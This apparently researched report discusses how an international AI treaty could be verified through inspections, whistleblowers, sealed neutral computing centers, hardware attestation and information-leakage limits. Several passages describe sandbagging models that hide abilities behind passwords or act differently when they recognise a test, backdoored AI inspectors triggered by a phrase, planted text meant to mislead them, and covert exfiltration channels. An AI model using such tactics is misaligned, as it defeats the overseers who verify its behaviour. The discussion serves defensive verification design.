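If 1% of the records are false and an inspector checks 300 at random, her chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At five minutes a record, this takes 25 hours. The chance is almost the same whether the archive holds 100,000 records or ten million. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, she needs roughly 3/*p* checks for a 95% chance, so she must check about 3,000 if only one record in 1,000 is false.

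A cheating state would try to keep *p* small. It could hide a forbidden training run in a single false entry among 100,000, and 300 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. The international body could avoid this by sampling chip-hours instead of entries, picking a chip and an hour at random and asking what that chip was doing. A run that used 1% of the site's computing would make up about 1% of the sample, however few entries described it. If the host had left the run out of the log, the inspector could detect it only if a separate measurement showed that the chip had been busy when the log listed no job for it.

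The formula also assumes that an inspector recognizes and reports every false record she checks. Let *d* be the probability that she does both. The chance of a report becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If the forgeries fool her nine times in ten, *d* is 0.1, and the 300 checks that gave a 95% chance now give about 26%. She would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. If she has orders to report nothing, *d* is zero, and no number of checks will produce a report.

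### Inspectors under orders

An inspected state could deceive its inspectors or recruit them. It could show an honest engineer a forged log, and she would report in good faith that all was well. Or it could tell her the truth and order her to keep quiet. In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. An American who told an international official about a secret program without permission could go to prison. Either government might get an engineer's silence without threats, since someone who has spent her career on secret defense work may sincerely believe that the program keeps her country safe.

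Beijing also has reason to expect the inspectors to lie if Washington is cheating, because a government willing to break a treaty would probably be willing to order a cover-up. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington is hiding a run that uses 1% of the site's computing. If Beijing were sure that the inspectors were honest and could recognize a forgery, a clean report on 300 samples would reduce its suspicion to about 1%. But if it believes that a cheating Washington could make its inspectors lie nine times in ten, the same report would reduce its suspicion only to about 18%.

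Random selection helps against forged records, because the host cannot prepare only the records it expects to show. To keep either side from controlling the choice, each government could put a number in a sealed envelope, and the international body could add the two numbers and use the total to pick the records. The host must also finalize the log before anyone opens the envelopes, which requires tamper-evident records. Random selection does not help if an inspector finds a false record and keeps quiet.

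Duplicate checks can catch a careless or bribed inspector. Two engineers from different agencies could examine the same records without meeting, and the supervising body would look into any disagreement. If their government told both to report the same lie, however, their reports would match. The body could also mix in questions whose answers it already knew, perhaps from a satellite image or a power meter. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a similar practice at the IAEA, which compares what states declare with what its inspectors collect and with outside information such as news reports and trade data. Such questions would expose a state that lied widely, but a state that lied only about a single hidden run would answer them correctly.

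Video gave the IAEA some control at Parchin because the cameras could follow a technician's hands from the wall to the bag. In a data center, a camera that showed the engineer's screen would record secrets. If it showed only the engineer, viewers would learn that she had opened the right file but not what was in it. The host could film the screen and keep the recording on site under both sides' seals, to be opened only in a serious dispute by someone both accepted. The recording would be something like the control bag that Rauf suggested leaving in Iran. The possibility of a later viewing would give a dishonest engineer reason to worry without harming an honest one.

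If a host government orders its inspectors to lie, whistleblowers are the main remedy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, treats whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to check a state's declarations. Governments could set up whistleblower programs soon because the programs need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

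The chance that someone reports a violation rises with the number of people who know about it. If each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and 64% with 50. Host-national inspection could therefore be useful even if most inspectors would obey an order to lie. If the supervising body drew new inspectors by lot for each visit, the state would have to reveal the violation to more people each time or produce forgeries good enough to fool them all.

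History suggests that 2% may be optimistic and that people in a secret program do not decide independently. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet more than 15 years passed between the ban and Pasechnik's defection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, described Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him from Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

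A treaty would need to make reporting lawful as well as safer. American law protects intelligence employees who take concerns to an inspector general or certain members of Congress, but not those who take them to a foreign official. Both countries would have to make it legal for inspectors to report a short list of violations to the international body. The body would also need to interview every inspector privately, so that nobody drew suspicion by requesting an interview, and to find a country willing to resettle those who spoke up. A Chinese engineer might still say nothing for fear of what would happen to parents in China.

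## Automated inspection that keeps people away from the secrets

A human inspector remembers what she saw, and her government can order her to talk or to keep quiet. Automated inspection would have a machine do the examination, and the machine could erase the data afterward. Nuclear scientists have built a machine of this kind for weapons material, and computer scientists have begun testing parts of one for AI.

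### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency monitor material from dismantled nuclear weapons. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes in *The Trilateral Initiative* a system under which the two countries could submit the material in classified forms, irreversibly and indefinitely.

IAEA inspectors normally measure the amount and composition of nuclear material and compare the results with what the country has declared. They could not do that with a weapon component, because the measurements would help reveal how the weapon works. Experts from the three parties therefore designed a system with an information barrier, as Britain and Norway later did. One instrument would count neutrons to estimate how much plutonium a sealed container held, and another would analyze gamma rays to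 find the plutonium's composition. A computer would compare the results with agreed thresholds, and the inspectors would see only whether the container had passed.

The host worried that the machine might leak the measurements, while the inspectors worried that the host might have rigged it to pass everything. The inspectors could not check this by looking at the measurements. They could test the machine on unclassified plutonium with known properties, but the real components might be quite unlike those samples.

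The parties also drafted a model agreement, and in 2000 a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called on them to finish the work and put it into practice. But both countries had new presidents by 2001, and their governments decided, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the machine and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but neither country has submitted a classified component to the agency. Shea and Rockwood suggest in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft agreement could still be the basis for a new one.

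The project ended for political reasons, so a working machine would not be enough to produce an AI treaty. The machine would also be harder to build, because the plutonium system checked a few properties of one container at a time, while an AI treaty might require checking months of work on thousands of chips.

### Sealed records and a neutral computer

Harack and colleagues propose that the inspected state's data center make a tamper-evident record of its AI work, which software in a neutral data center would check later. Human assessors at the neutral center would settle disputes.

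The recording relies on cryptographic commitments. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, called a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and the method assumes that nobody can find a second file with the same one. The host would add a random number to each file before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against its fingerprint. The host could then hand over the fingerprints immediately and keep the files secret.

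If China wanted to check the American military data center in Nevada in this way, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the hardware in Nevada as well as in the neutral center, and both sites then stay under joint monitoring.
2. As the Nevada chips work, agreed equipment makes commitments to the code, inputs and outputs and sends them to both governments. The United States keeps the full records.
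3. Later, the United States sends the encrypted records to the neutral center, where a computer recalculates the fingerprints. If they do not match, someone has altered the records.
4. China sends its tests, whose contents it can keep secret. The computer runs them on the records and can repeat part of the original work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Confidential computing, which runs programs on protected hardware, prevents each side from reading the other's data.
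5. Both governments receive the verdict.
6. The center deletes the records and the tests.

The tests would run on the actual records, so inspectors could use them to answer much more detailed questions than they could with a power meter. Washington could also wait until an operation was over before sending the records.

Nothing would enter or leave the neutral center unless both governments agreed. Each government might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the center's memory without the other's consent, in case someone attacked the building. Harack and colleagues suggest having several centers in different countries, so that no host could gain influence by threatening to shut one down. They think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. They note that no civilian AI data center is thought to be safe from a serious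 attack by a state with strong hacking skills.

The scheme can check only rules that software can apply to digital records. It would not cover an AI system that used the internet while working, because outside websites could carry information in and out. China would also need to know that the Nevada chips had done only the recorded work. To show this, Harack and colleagues propose a "digital perimeter", a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. The host could cut the site off from all networks or put monitoring devices on every cable. In another version, equipment at the boundary would encrypt everything that left, using keys from both governments, so the host could not use its own finished model until the rival released a key. A company might accept that for a commercial model, but it is hard to imagine an army doing so.

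### Equipment that records what the chips did

Some AI chips can already make the commitments themselves, using confidential computing. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip encrypts the data in its memory and uses a key based on that number to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, a process called attestation. A cloud company could then read the data only by colluding with the manufacturer. That protects a bank that rents computers well, but Beijing would worry about Washington colluding with an American chipmaker.

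*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world, fingerprint everything that passed and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting state. Passive glass splitters would give each government a copy of what the other's components transmitted, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. The inspecting state could later ask to check randomly chosen records in a secure facility.

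The host might try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work in ordinary network traffic. Messages contain fields that computers fill with arbitrary numbers, and the host could encode data in them. The device would overwrite these fields with random numbers that the two governments had generated together. It would also release messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing could not carry information.

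When a computer repeats an AI model's work, tiny differences in arithmetic can change the words it chooses, so a checker has to tolerate small mismatches. This leaves a serious gap, because a cheating host could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A military site would probably send out much less text. Software that repeats its work exactly would close most of the gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published some in April 2026. The device exists only as a design, although its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

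Baker and colleagues would combine several sources of evidence. They describe six layers of verification. Three rely on people, such as whistleblowers, and the other three are technical:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may distrust the suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
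| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, and secured chips repeat samples of the declared work | The analysis needs a separate trusted computer cluster |

They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Using two layers would help. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheater with a 20% chance of beating one method and a 5% chance of beating another has a 1% chance of beating both. This assumes that the methods fail independently, but a state that controls the building might be able to attack both at once. More sensors can also mean more leaks. Someone who measures a chip's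 power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes extract data from it, even when the chip is using confidential computing.

Another proposal would put the AI chip and a small supervising processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device could show that a test had run on the right model while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote that paper, estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the idea still requires research and development.

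Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler setup that reads no code or data. Engineers would connect a group of chips, for example 128, closely together but give the group a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector would need to see the cables and monitor the site but would not need the code.

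### What researchers have tested

Nobody has tried the whole scheme. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test so far, in which outside evaluators tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The questions and the model both went into one protected Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, so Google did not see the questions and the evaluators did not receive the model. The paper reports a computing overhead of less than 5%, citing Nvidia. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. A 2024 trial of the same approach used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions.

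Before the test could run, both sides had to approve the code. Either side could black out part of its own code, and the system would guarantee that the hidden part used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. This is a promising solution to a problem rival governments would also have, but the trial did not fully achieve it. Some of Google's code relied on proprietary parts that would have taken too long to replace, so the evaluators agreed to proceed without being able to inspect it.

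A rival would reject other features of the test too. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services also checked the chip's signature, so it was helping to verify its own systems. The evaluators read the model's answers, whereas a treaty machine would release only a verdict. Trask and colleagues found that the main delay came from legal agreements and code review rather than computing, and two militaries would probably take longer over those steps.

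This kind of protection is not yet routine even for commercial models. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered it through their ordinary model services, although Nvidia documents it for two generations of its chips.

Checking how someone trained a model is a separate problem. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that fingerprints a model at every training step and links the fingerprints so that later changes break the chain. The software then repeats a few randomly chosen steps to check them. On a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The most advanced models are hundreds of times larger. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot alter a scrambled program running on the trainer's own computer. This assumption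 may be reasonable for a university, but not for a state with a skilled intelligence service.

The method also requires the checker to have the model's starting state. *ReplayAudit* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it repeats selected stretches of training and reveals their model states and data. Rivals could therefore use such methods only inside something like the neutral center. *OVIG* (2026) adds that training is difficult to repeat exactly on systems optimized for speed.

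### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid most of these arguments over hardware. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The United States could send China a file proving that a committed model came from a declared training process that stayed under the limit. China would check the file on its own computers, so it would not have to trust an American chip. The proof would cover only that model, and China would still need another way to rule out undeclared models.

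Proving each step of a large model's training would take an enormous amount of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion, a step that took one second for the smaller model would take about 28 hours for the larger one, and a run of 100,000 steps would take more than 300 years. Many machines could share the work, but they would be expensive.

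*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answers that is much faster than a full proof. The operator commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, then reveals a few along randomly chosen paths through the model. This has two drawbacks for a military. The revealed numbers may give away something about the model, a problem the paper leaves to future work. Any one path also has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a cheater who changes a single unit in a layer of 10,000, so the checker might need about 30,000 paths to be 95% sure of finding the change.

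### AI systems as inspectors

Ordinary software can check whether a training run exceeded a limit, but it cannot easily judge an explanation. Suppose again that the records of a military data center show three weeks of heavy computing, and the host says it was a cryptography project. An AI system could read all the job records and code inside the neutral center, report whether they fit that explanation, and then be deleted. It could read far more than a human assessor and, unlike the assessor, would not have to be isolated for years afterward.

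Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted AI systems as one possible way to check complex claims without revealing secrets, but they say this depends on favorable advances in AI. The governments would first have to agree on a system. Each would suspect that a model from the other had hidden behavior, such as approving any file that contained a certain phrase. They could choose a public model that both had examined, but then the host could test forged records on its own copy until some passed. The host would also write many of the documents the model read, and could plant text in them to mislead it.

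Each government could instead supply its own AI inspector. If both gave the same answer, the center would release it, and if they disagreed, the dispute could go to a human assessor. The host would then worry about what the rival's AI was looking for, as it does with secret tests.

The inspecting state might also want reasons for the answer, especially an unwelcome one, and a written explanation could contain secrets. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that at least lets both sides see what is disclosed. In its test, an AI wrote an investigation report inside protected hardware, and the system recorded a signed declaration of the text before sending it. The user and the service provider could both read the text and the stated reason for releasing it. The report omitted the secret only because the AI had chosen to black it out. A host government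 would probably want to approve each report before its release.

### Military data centers in secret locations

Armed forces have another reason to refuse a scheme that begins with a joint inspection, because the inspectors would learn where the computers were. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some of the computers in shipping containers. Engineers from both countries would inspect and seal each container at a shared facility. The host could then move it anywhere, and the equipment inside would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it. These messages would pass through the host's network, which would hide where they came from. If the messages stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection.

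The evidence could reveal a container's location. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and check when the container's sensors detected it. Seismic waves travel several kilometers a second, so a reading accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance to within about a kilometer, and a few such events would give the position. The host could use better shielding and less precise sensors, or give the readings only to the neutral center's software.

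Repairs are another problem, since nobody could replace a broken chip without breaking the seal. Operators would have to build in spare capacity and accept a gradual loss of performance. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative and doubt that armed forces would agree to have everything in the containers checked. They describe a compromise in which states could run finished models in hidden containers but would have to train new ones in large data centers at known sites.

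### How much 400 verdicts could reveal

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If the neutral center ran 400 tests in a year and released only a yes or no for each, it could reveal at most 400 bits, or 50 bytes. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking all of it at that rate would take 20 billion years.

The 400 verdicts would usually reveal much less. If the inspecting state already expects a yes with probability *q*, the average information in the answer is

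−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits. When *q* is 0.99, this is about 0.08 bits, so 400 answers would carry an average of about 32 bits, or 4 bytes.

Even 50 bytes can hold a valuable secret if someone chooses what goes into them. Identifying any spot on Earth to within ten meters takes about 43 bits, so a corrupted machine could reveal the locations of nine secret bases in 400 verdicts. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspecting state could also test whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, and learn from a "no" how to hide its tanks.

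The limit of 400 bits holds only if nothing else leaves the center. If the machine could release each verdict at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, a hidden program could use the timing to send ten more bits with each one, raising the total to 4,400 bits (550 bytes). Allowing a third result, such as "test failed to run", would by itself raise the total from 400 to 634 bits. The machine should therefore publish its verdicts on a fixed schedule and report a test that fails to run as a failure to comply, even though that would cause some false alarms.

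The governments must also agree on the tests in advance. Otherwise the inspecting state could keep adding tests, each based on the last answer. With 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, it could pick out one building from a million. A fixed list lets the host look for tests unrelated to the treaty. But a host that can read every test can also prepare for them, and if it refuses a reasonable one, the inspecting state may take that as a sign of cheating. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral experts could read the secret tests, or that several countries could develop tests separately and compare the results.

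### What could defeat the machine

Hardware flaws are the hardest to rule out. An advanced chip has billions of parts, and someone could add a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging. Engineers cannot repair a malicious circuit with a software update. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, whose 2026 survey Cankaya and colleagues cite, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Engineers can examine a finished chip layer by layer, but this destroys it, so the two governments could buy extra chips, examine a random sample this way and use the rest. They could build the checking equipment with older, simpler chips that they had made together.

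Even a well-designed chip may be vulnerable to an attacker with physical access. Harack and colleagues assume that a major power with unrestricted physical access to a machine could defeat any protection in it, so they would rely on cameras, seals and sensors around the hardware as well as on the hardware itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

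Even if the machine worked perfectly, its tests could give the wrong answer. Developers can train a model to perform badly unless the user enters a secret password. Such a model would look weak in a test of dangerous abilities, and its owner could unlock it later. A model might also behave differently if it could recognize the test, which is one reason to keep the questions secret. The neutral center could search the training code and data for signs of a password. It could also use the same code to train small models on known data, then check whether the declared model was much weaker than expected from the results. These checks would make cheating harder, but a developer might still get around them.

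### Who checks the machine

People would have to check the machine, and both governments would want their own engineers to examine the circuit boards and read the checking software. Neither the hardware nor the software has to be secret, and Harack and colleagues recommend developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws. If the engineers examine the neutral center before any records arrive, they won't need clearances because the building won't contain any secrets yet.

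The clearance problem returns at the military data center because it is already in use and often needs repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. Not every interruption would require opening a rack, but when technicians did open one, China would want to know that they were not secretly installing something else. Its inspectors could watch the repairs, or the host could bring failed equipment out to a room where both sides could examine it. An inspector would need permission only to enter one corridor and see one piece of hardware, which a disclosure authorization could cover. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI computers away from weapons and other secret equipment, so that a visitor walking past would learn little.

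The engineers who knew the machine best would also know its weaknesses. A Chinese engineer who found a flaw in the checking software could report it or pass it to Chinese intelligence, which might use it to read American records in the neutral center. Neither government could vet the other's team, so each would need enough experts of its own to find the same flaws.

Britain's experience with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei shows how difficult such checks can be. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury, England, where Huawei employees vetted by the British government examined the company's software for security problems. By 2018 the center's oversight board could offer only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the staff could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had examined.

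## How much of a secret AI program must be seen to check a rule

If a state could prove its compliance without showing any secrets, no foreign inspector would need a clearance. How much it would have to reveal depends on the rule. An inspector can check a limit on the number of chips by walking through a building, but might have to learn how an army fights to check a limit on AI in weapons.

The table lists four rules a treaty might contain and the deepest level of inspection each would require. Level 1 covers buildings, power and chips, and level 2 covers records of what the chips ran. Level 3 covers models, code, data and test results, and level 4 covers operational use.

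| Rule | What someone would have to see | Deepest level | Who could plausibly see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on computing power, or a duty to declare large training runs | Chip counts, power readings and an account of how the chips spent their time | 2 | A rival's inspectors for the counts; neutral inspectors, host-national inspectors or machines for the records |
| A ban on certain training content or abilities | Training data, code and proof that they produced the model | 3 | Host-national inspectors or machines, with a neutral assessor for disputes |
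| A safety test before use | The test, its result and proof that the tested model is the one in service | 3, plus one fact from 4 | Host-national inspectors or machines; neutral inspectors for the results |
| A limit on use in weapons | Weapon designs, installed software or records of operations | 4 | Host-national inspectors; neutral assessors perhaps years later |

Allied inspectors could see more than neutral ones at every level, but a rival would have little reason to believe them.

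### What a visitor learns in a data hall

Harack and colleagues think that an inspector using only her own senses is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive in a data center. She would see the layout of the building, the machines and the cables between them, which she came to check. They draw confidence from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its inspectors entered missile bases, where there was far more to notice, and the two governments still agreed on inspection rules.

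Nobody appears to have tested this judgment. It is convincing about what an inspector might discover by accident, since an AI chip looks the same whether it is sorting mail or selecting targets, but less convincing about the facts the inspector was sent to collect, because the number of chips in a military hall and the hall's address are themselves sensitive.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that governments could accept declaring the locations of their data centers because they have accepted similar or more sensitive disclosures before. Nearly all countries have declared where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Satellites can find most large data centers anyway, so a declaration would reveal more about small, hidden clusters than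 about large sites.

Harack and colleagues also consider it infeasible to inspect all of the world's millions of AI chips often. They would have inspectors check all the equipment once, then return for repairs, disputes and occasional random checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use but notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which adds destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

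### Accounting for chip-hours

A cap on computing power is the easiest of the four rules to check because it concerns a quantity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, five of which need no access to the suspected country: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. These could reveal a large undeclared data center but are much weaker at showing what a known one is doing. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors on site would probably need chips that log their own activity to tell.

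With such logs, the host could show that it had no computing time to spare for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The host records its chips' work in a registry that inspectors can check. Both sides then see whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

How much computing the host must account for depends on the cap on a single run. For example, if the cap is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a forbidden run would need about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the host would have to account for at least 92% of them and could leave out a few of its most secret projects. If better algorithms led the governments to lower the cap to 10²⁵, the host would have to account for more than 99% and could leave out almost no secret work.

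A state could also spread one run over several sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across the country. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might need to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement might at first exempt a limited number of sites or jobs from some checks, to ease armed forces into the system. These exemptions would give a rival a rough idea of how much computing power went to secret work.

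### Measurements that do not open the box

Logs can be false, so the inspecting state would want a physical measurement to compare them with. The classic example comes from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, although the two were identical from the outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. American inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, without opening the missile. The two governments did not settle the detailed inspection procedures until December 1989, two years after signing the treaty.

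Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, argue that AI has no equivalent of a neutron reading, which experts can check against an objective standard. No measurement shows in advance that an AI system will do harm.

Electric current may be a usable signal of whether a chip is training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained models, ran them or sat idle. Software learned to recognize the permitted work, which was running models and idling, and flagged everything else.

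The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of it in five ways. When it monitored a day of recordings continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The sensor measured power use and did not read code, data or weights. Harack and colleagues had doubted that power data could yet do this.

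The result comes from tests on one chip, using a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. Kimpson did not test a host that adjusted its disguises to beat the detector. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work, made on the host's own chips. If the host secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the site closely at the start.

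Measuring the current also creates a security problem, because power readings taken about 1,000 times a second can already leak data, and Kimpson sampled about 200,000 times a second. An army would probably insist on an information barrier, a sealed machine that would keep the recordings inside and output only an alarm.

Governments could avoid reading records or currents by using the slow cables that Scher and Thiergart suggest for small groups of chips. Harack and colleagues cite the pair's calculations that making a forbidden run about 100 times as difficult could mean limiting each group to roughly one megabit a second. Loading a one-terabyte model at that speed would take about three months, so engineers would need another way to install models, and inspectors would have to watch that too.

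None of these methods works at a site that inspectors do not know about. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but an earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. This seems more promising because few companies make advanced chips, but it would not find chips that a country hid before monitoring began.

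### Banned training content and banned abilities

A treaty might forbid training a model on certain material, such as detailed data on biological weapons. To check this, an inspector would have to know everything that went into the model. Harack and colleagues call this a training plan, which includes the data, code and settings. Anyone who had it could build nearly the same model, so it is about as valuable as the model itself. The researchers think the code may be the most sensitive part because it contains the developers' own discoveries. A partial plan, with the data but not the code, might be enough to check some rules, and they recommend more research on this.

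Even complete access might not be enough to check a rule. A model could learn something dangerous from ordinary scientific texts that no treaty would ban. A ban on training with another company's model would be even harder to check, because the host would have to show where all its data came from. One approach would be to track every answer that every large model gives, but Harack and colleagues consider this probably infeasible.

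A ban on certain abilities is hard to verify because a test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. Users keep finding new abilities for months after a model's release. A state could also cheat by hiding an ability behind a password, or by combining several permitted models into a system that can do more than any of them. Harack and colleagues suggest capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest that anyone thinks could be dangerous. Inspectors would then need to check computing power rather than abilities, and they could do that from records instead of the model's weights.

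Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model produces its answers from its internal numbers. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A state could therefore give a rival's inspectors a model's weights, the most valuable file it has, and still leave the rival unsure what the model could do.

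### What British staff found in Huawei's code

Britain's arrangement with Huawei is the best-documented case of one country's cleared citizens reading a foreign company's secret code. The staff of the Banbury center worked for Huawei's British subsidiary. From 2014 an oversight board with members from the government, Huawei and the network operators reported each year to Britain's National Security Adviser. Its confidence fell over time:

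- In 2016 it was satisfied. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the center had given assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated".
- In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance", according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18. The center had done the technical work required of it, and that work had exposed new risks.
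- In 2019 it repeated the warning and reported further serious problems in Huawei's engineering. Li and Soo, of the South China Morning Post, noted that the report ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects.
- In 2020 it saw only limited progress and left its level of assurance unchanged, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported. The center itself was doing well. Its skills had improved, and auditors from Ernst & Young had no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.
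- In 2021 it found "considerable progress" in some areas but no overall improvement over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

The government has not published a report since, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

Huawei replied in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding problems showed the arrangement was working. Outsiders had indeed found real faults that the company then had to address, but access to the code did not make the British government confident in the equipment. The staff could report only on the code they had, which was not necessarily the code running on the networks. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions would force Huawei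 to change its chips and British experts doubted they could vouch for the new equipment.

The Huawei case is encouraging about whether a company will open its code, but less so about what inspectors can learn from it. Huawei wanted to sell to British operators, so it had a commercial reason to cooperate that the PLA would not have. Its code also ran ordinary network equipment, and inspectors can learn what such a machine will do by reading its code carefully. An AI model's abilities come mostly from its weights, so inspectors could learn from its code how developers trained it but much less about how it would behave.

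### A safety test before use

Checking that a state has tested a model is easier than checking that the model is safe. The treaty might require each military to run an agreed test on every new model before using it. The inspecting state would have to know that the test took place, what the result was, and that the same model went into service. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the right model is tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective. Automated inspection could help with the first two, but they consider the science of testing too immature to ensure that the tests are effective.

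Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment that shows why the third is so hard. Researchers had five commercially available language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Most also took violent or nuclear actions, but rarely, and a short test can easily miss rare behavior. As with false records, a tester would need about 3,000 simulated crises for a 95% chance of catching a model that ordered a nuclear strike in one crisis out of 1,000.

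A test result might be secret, since a rival could learn how strong a model was from a high score on a test of cyberattack skills. Reporting only a pass or fail would reveal less. Someone would also have to check which model the armed forces were using, which is operational information. An automated check could compare the fingerprint of the installed model with that of the tested one, without an inspector seeing either. But armed forces replace and adjust their models often, and each change would need a new test. A government in a hurry, or at war, might not wait for it.

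### Limits on AI in weapons

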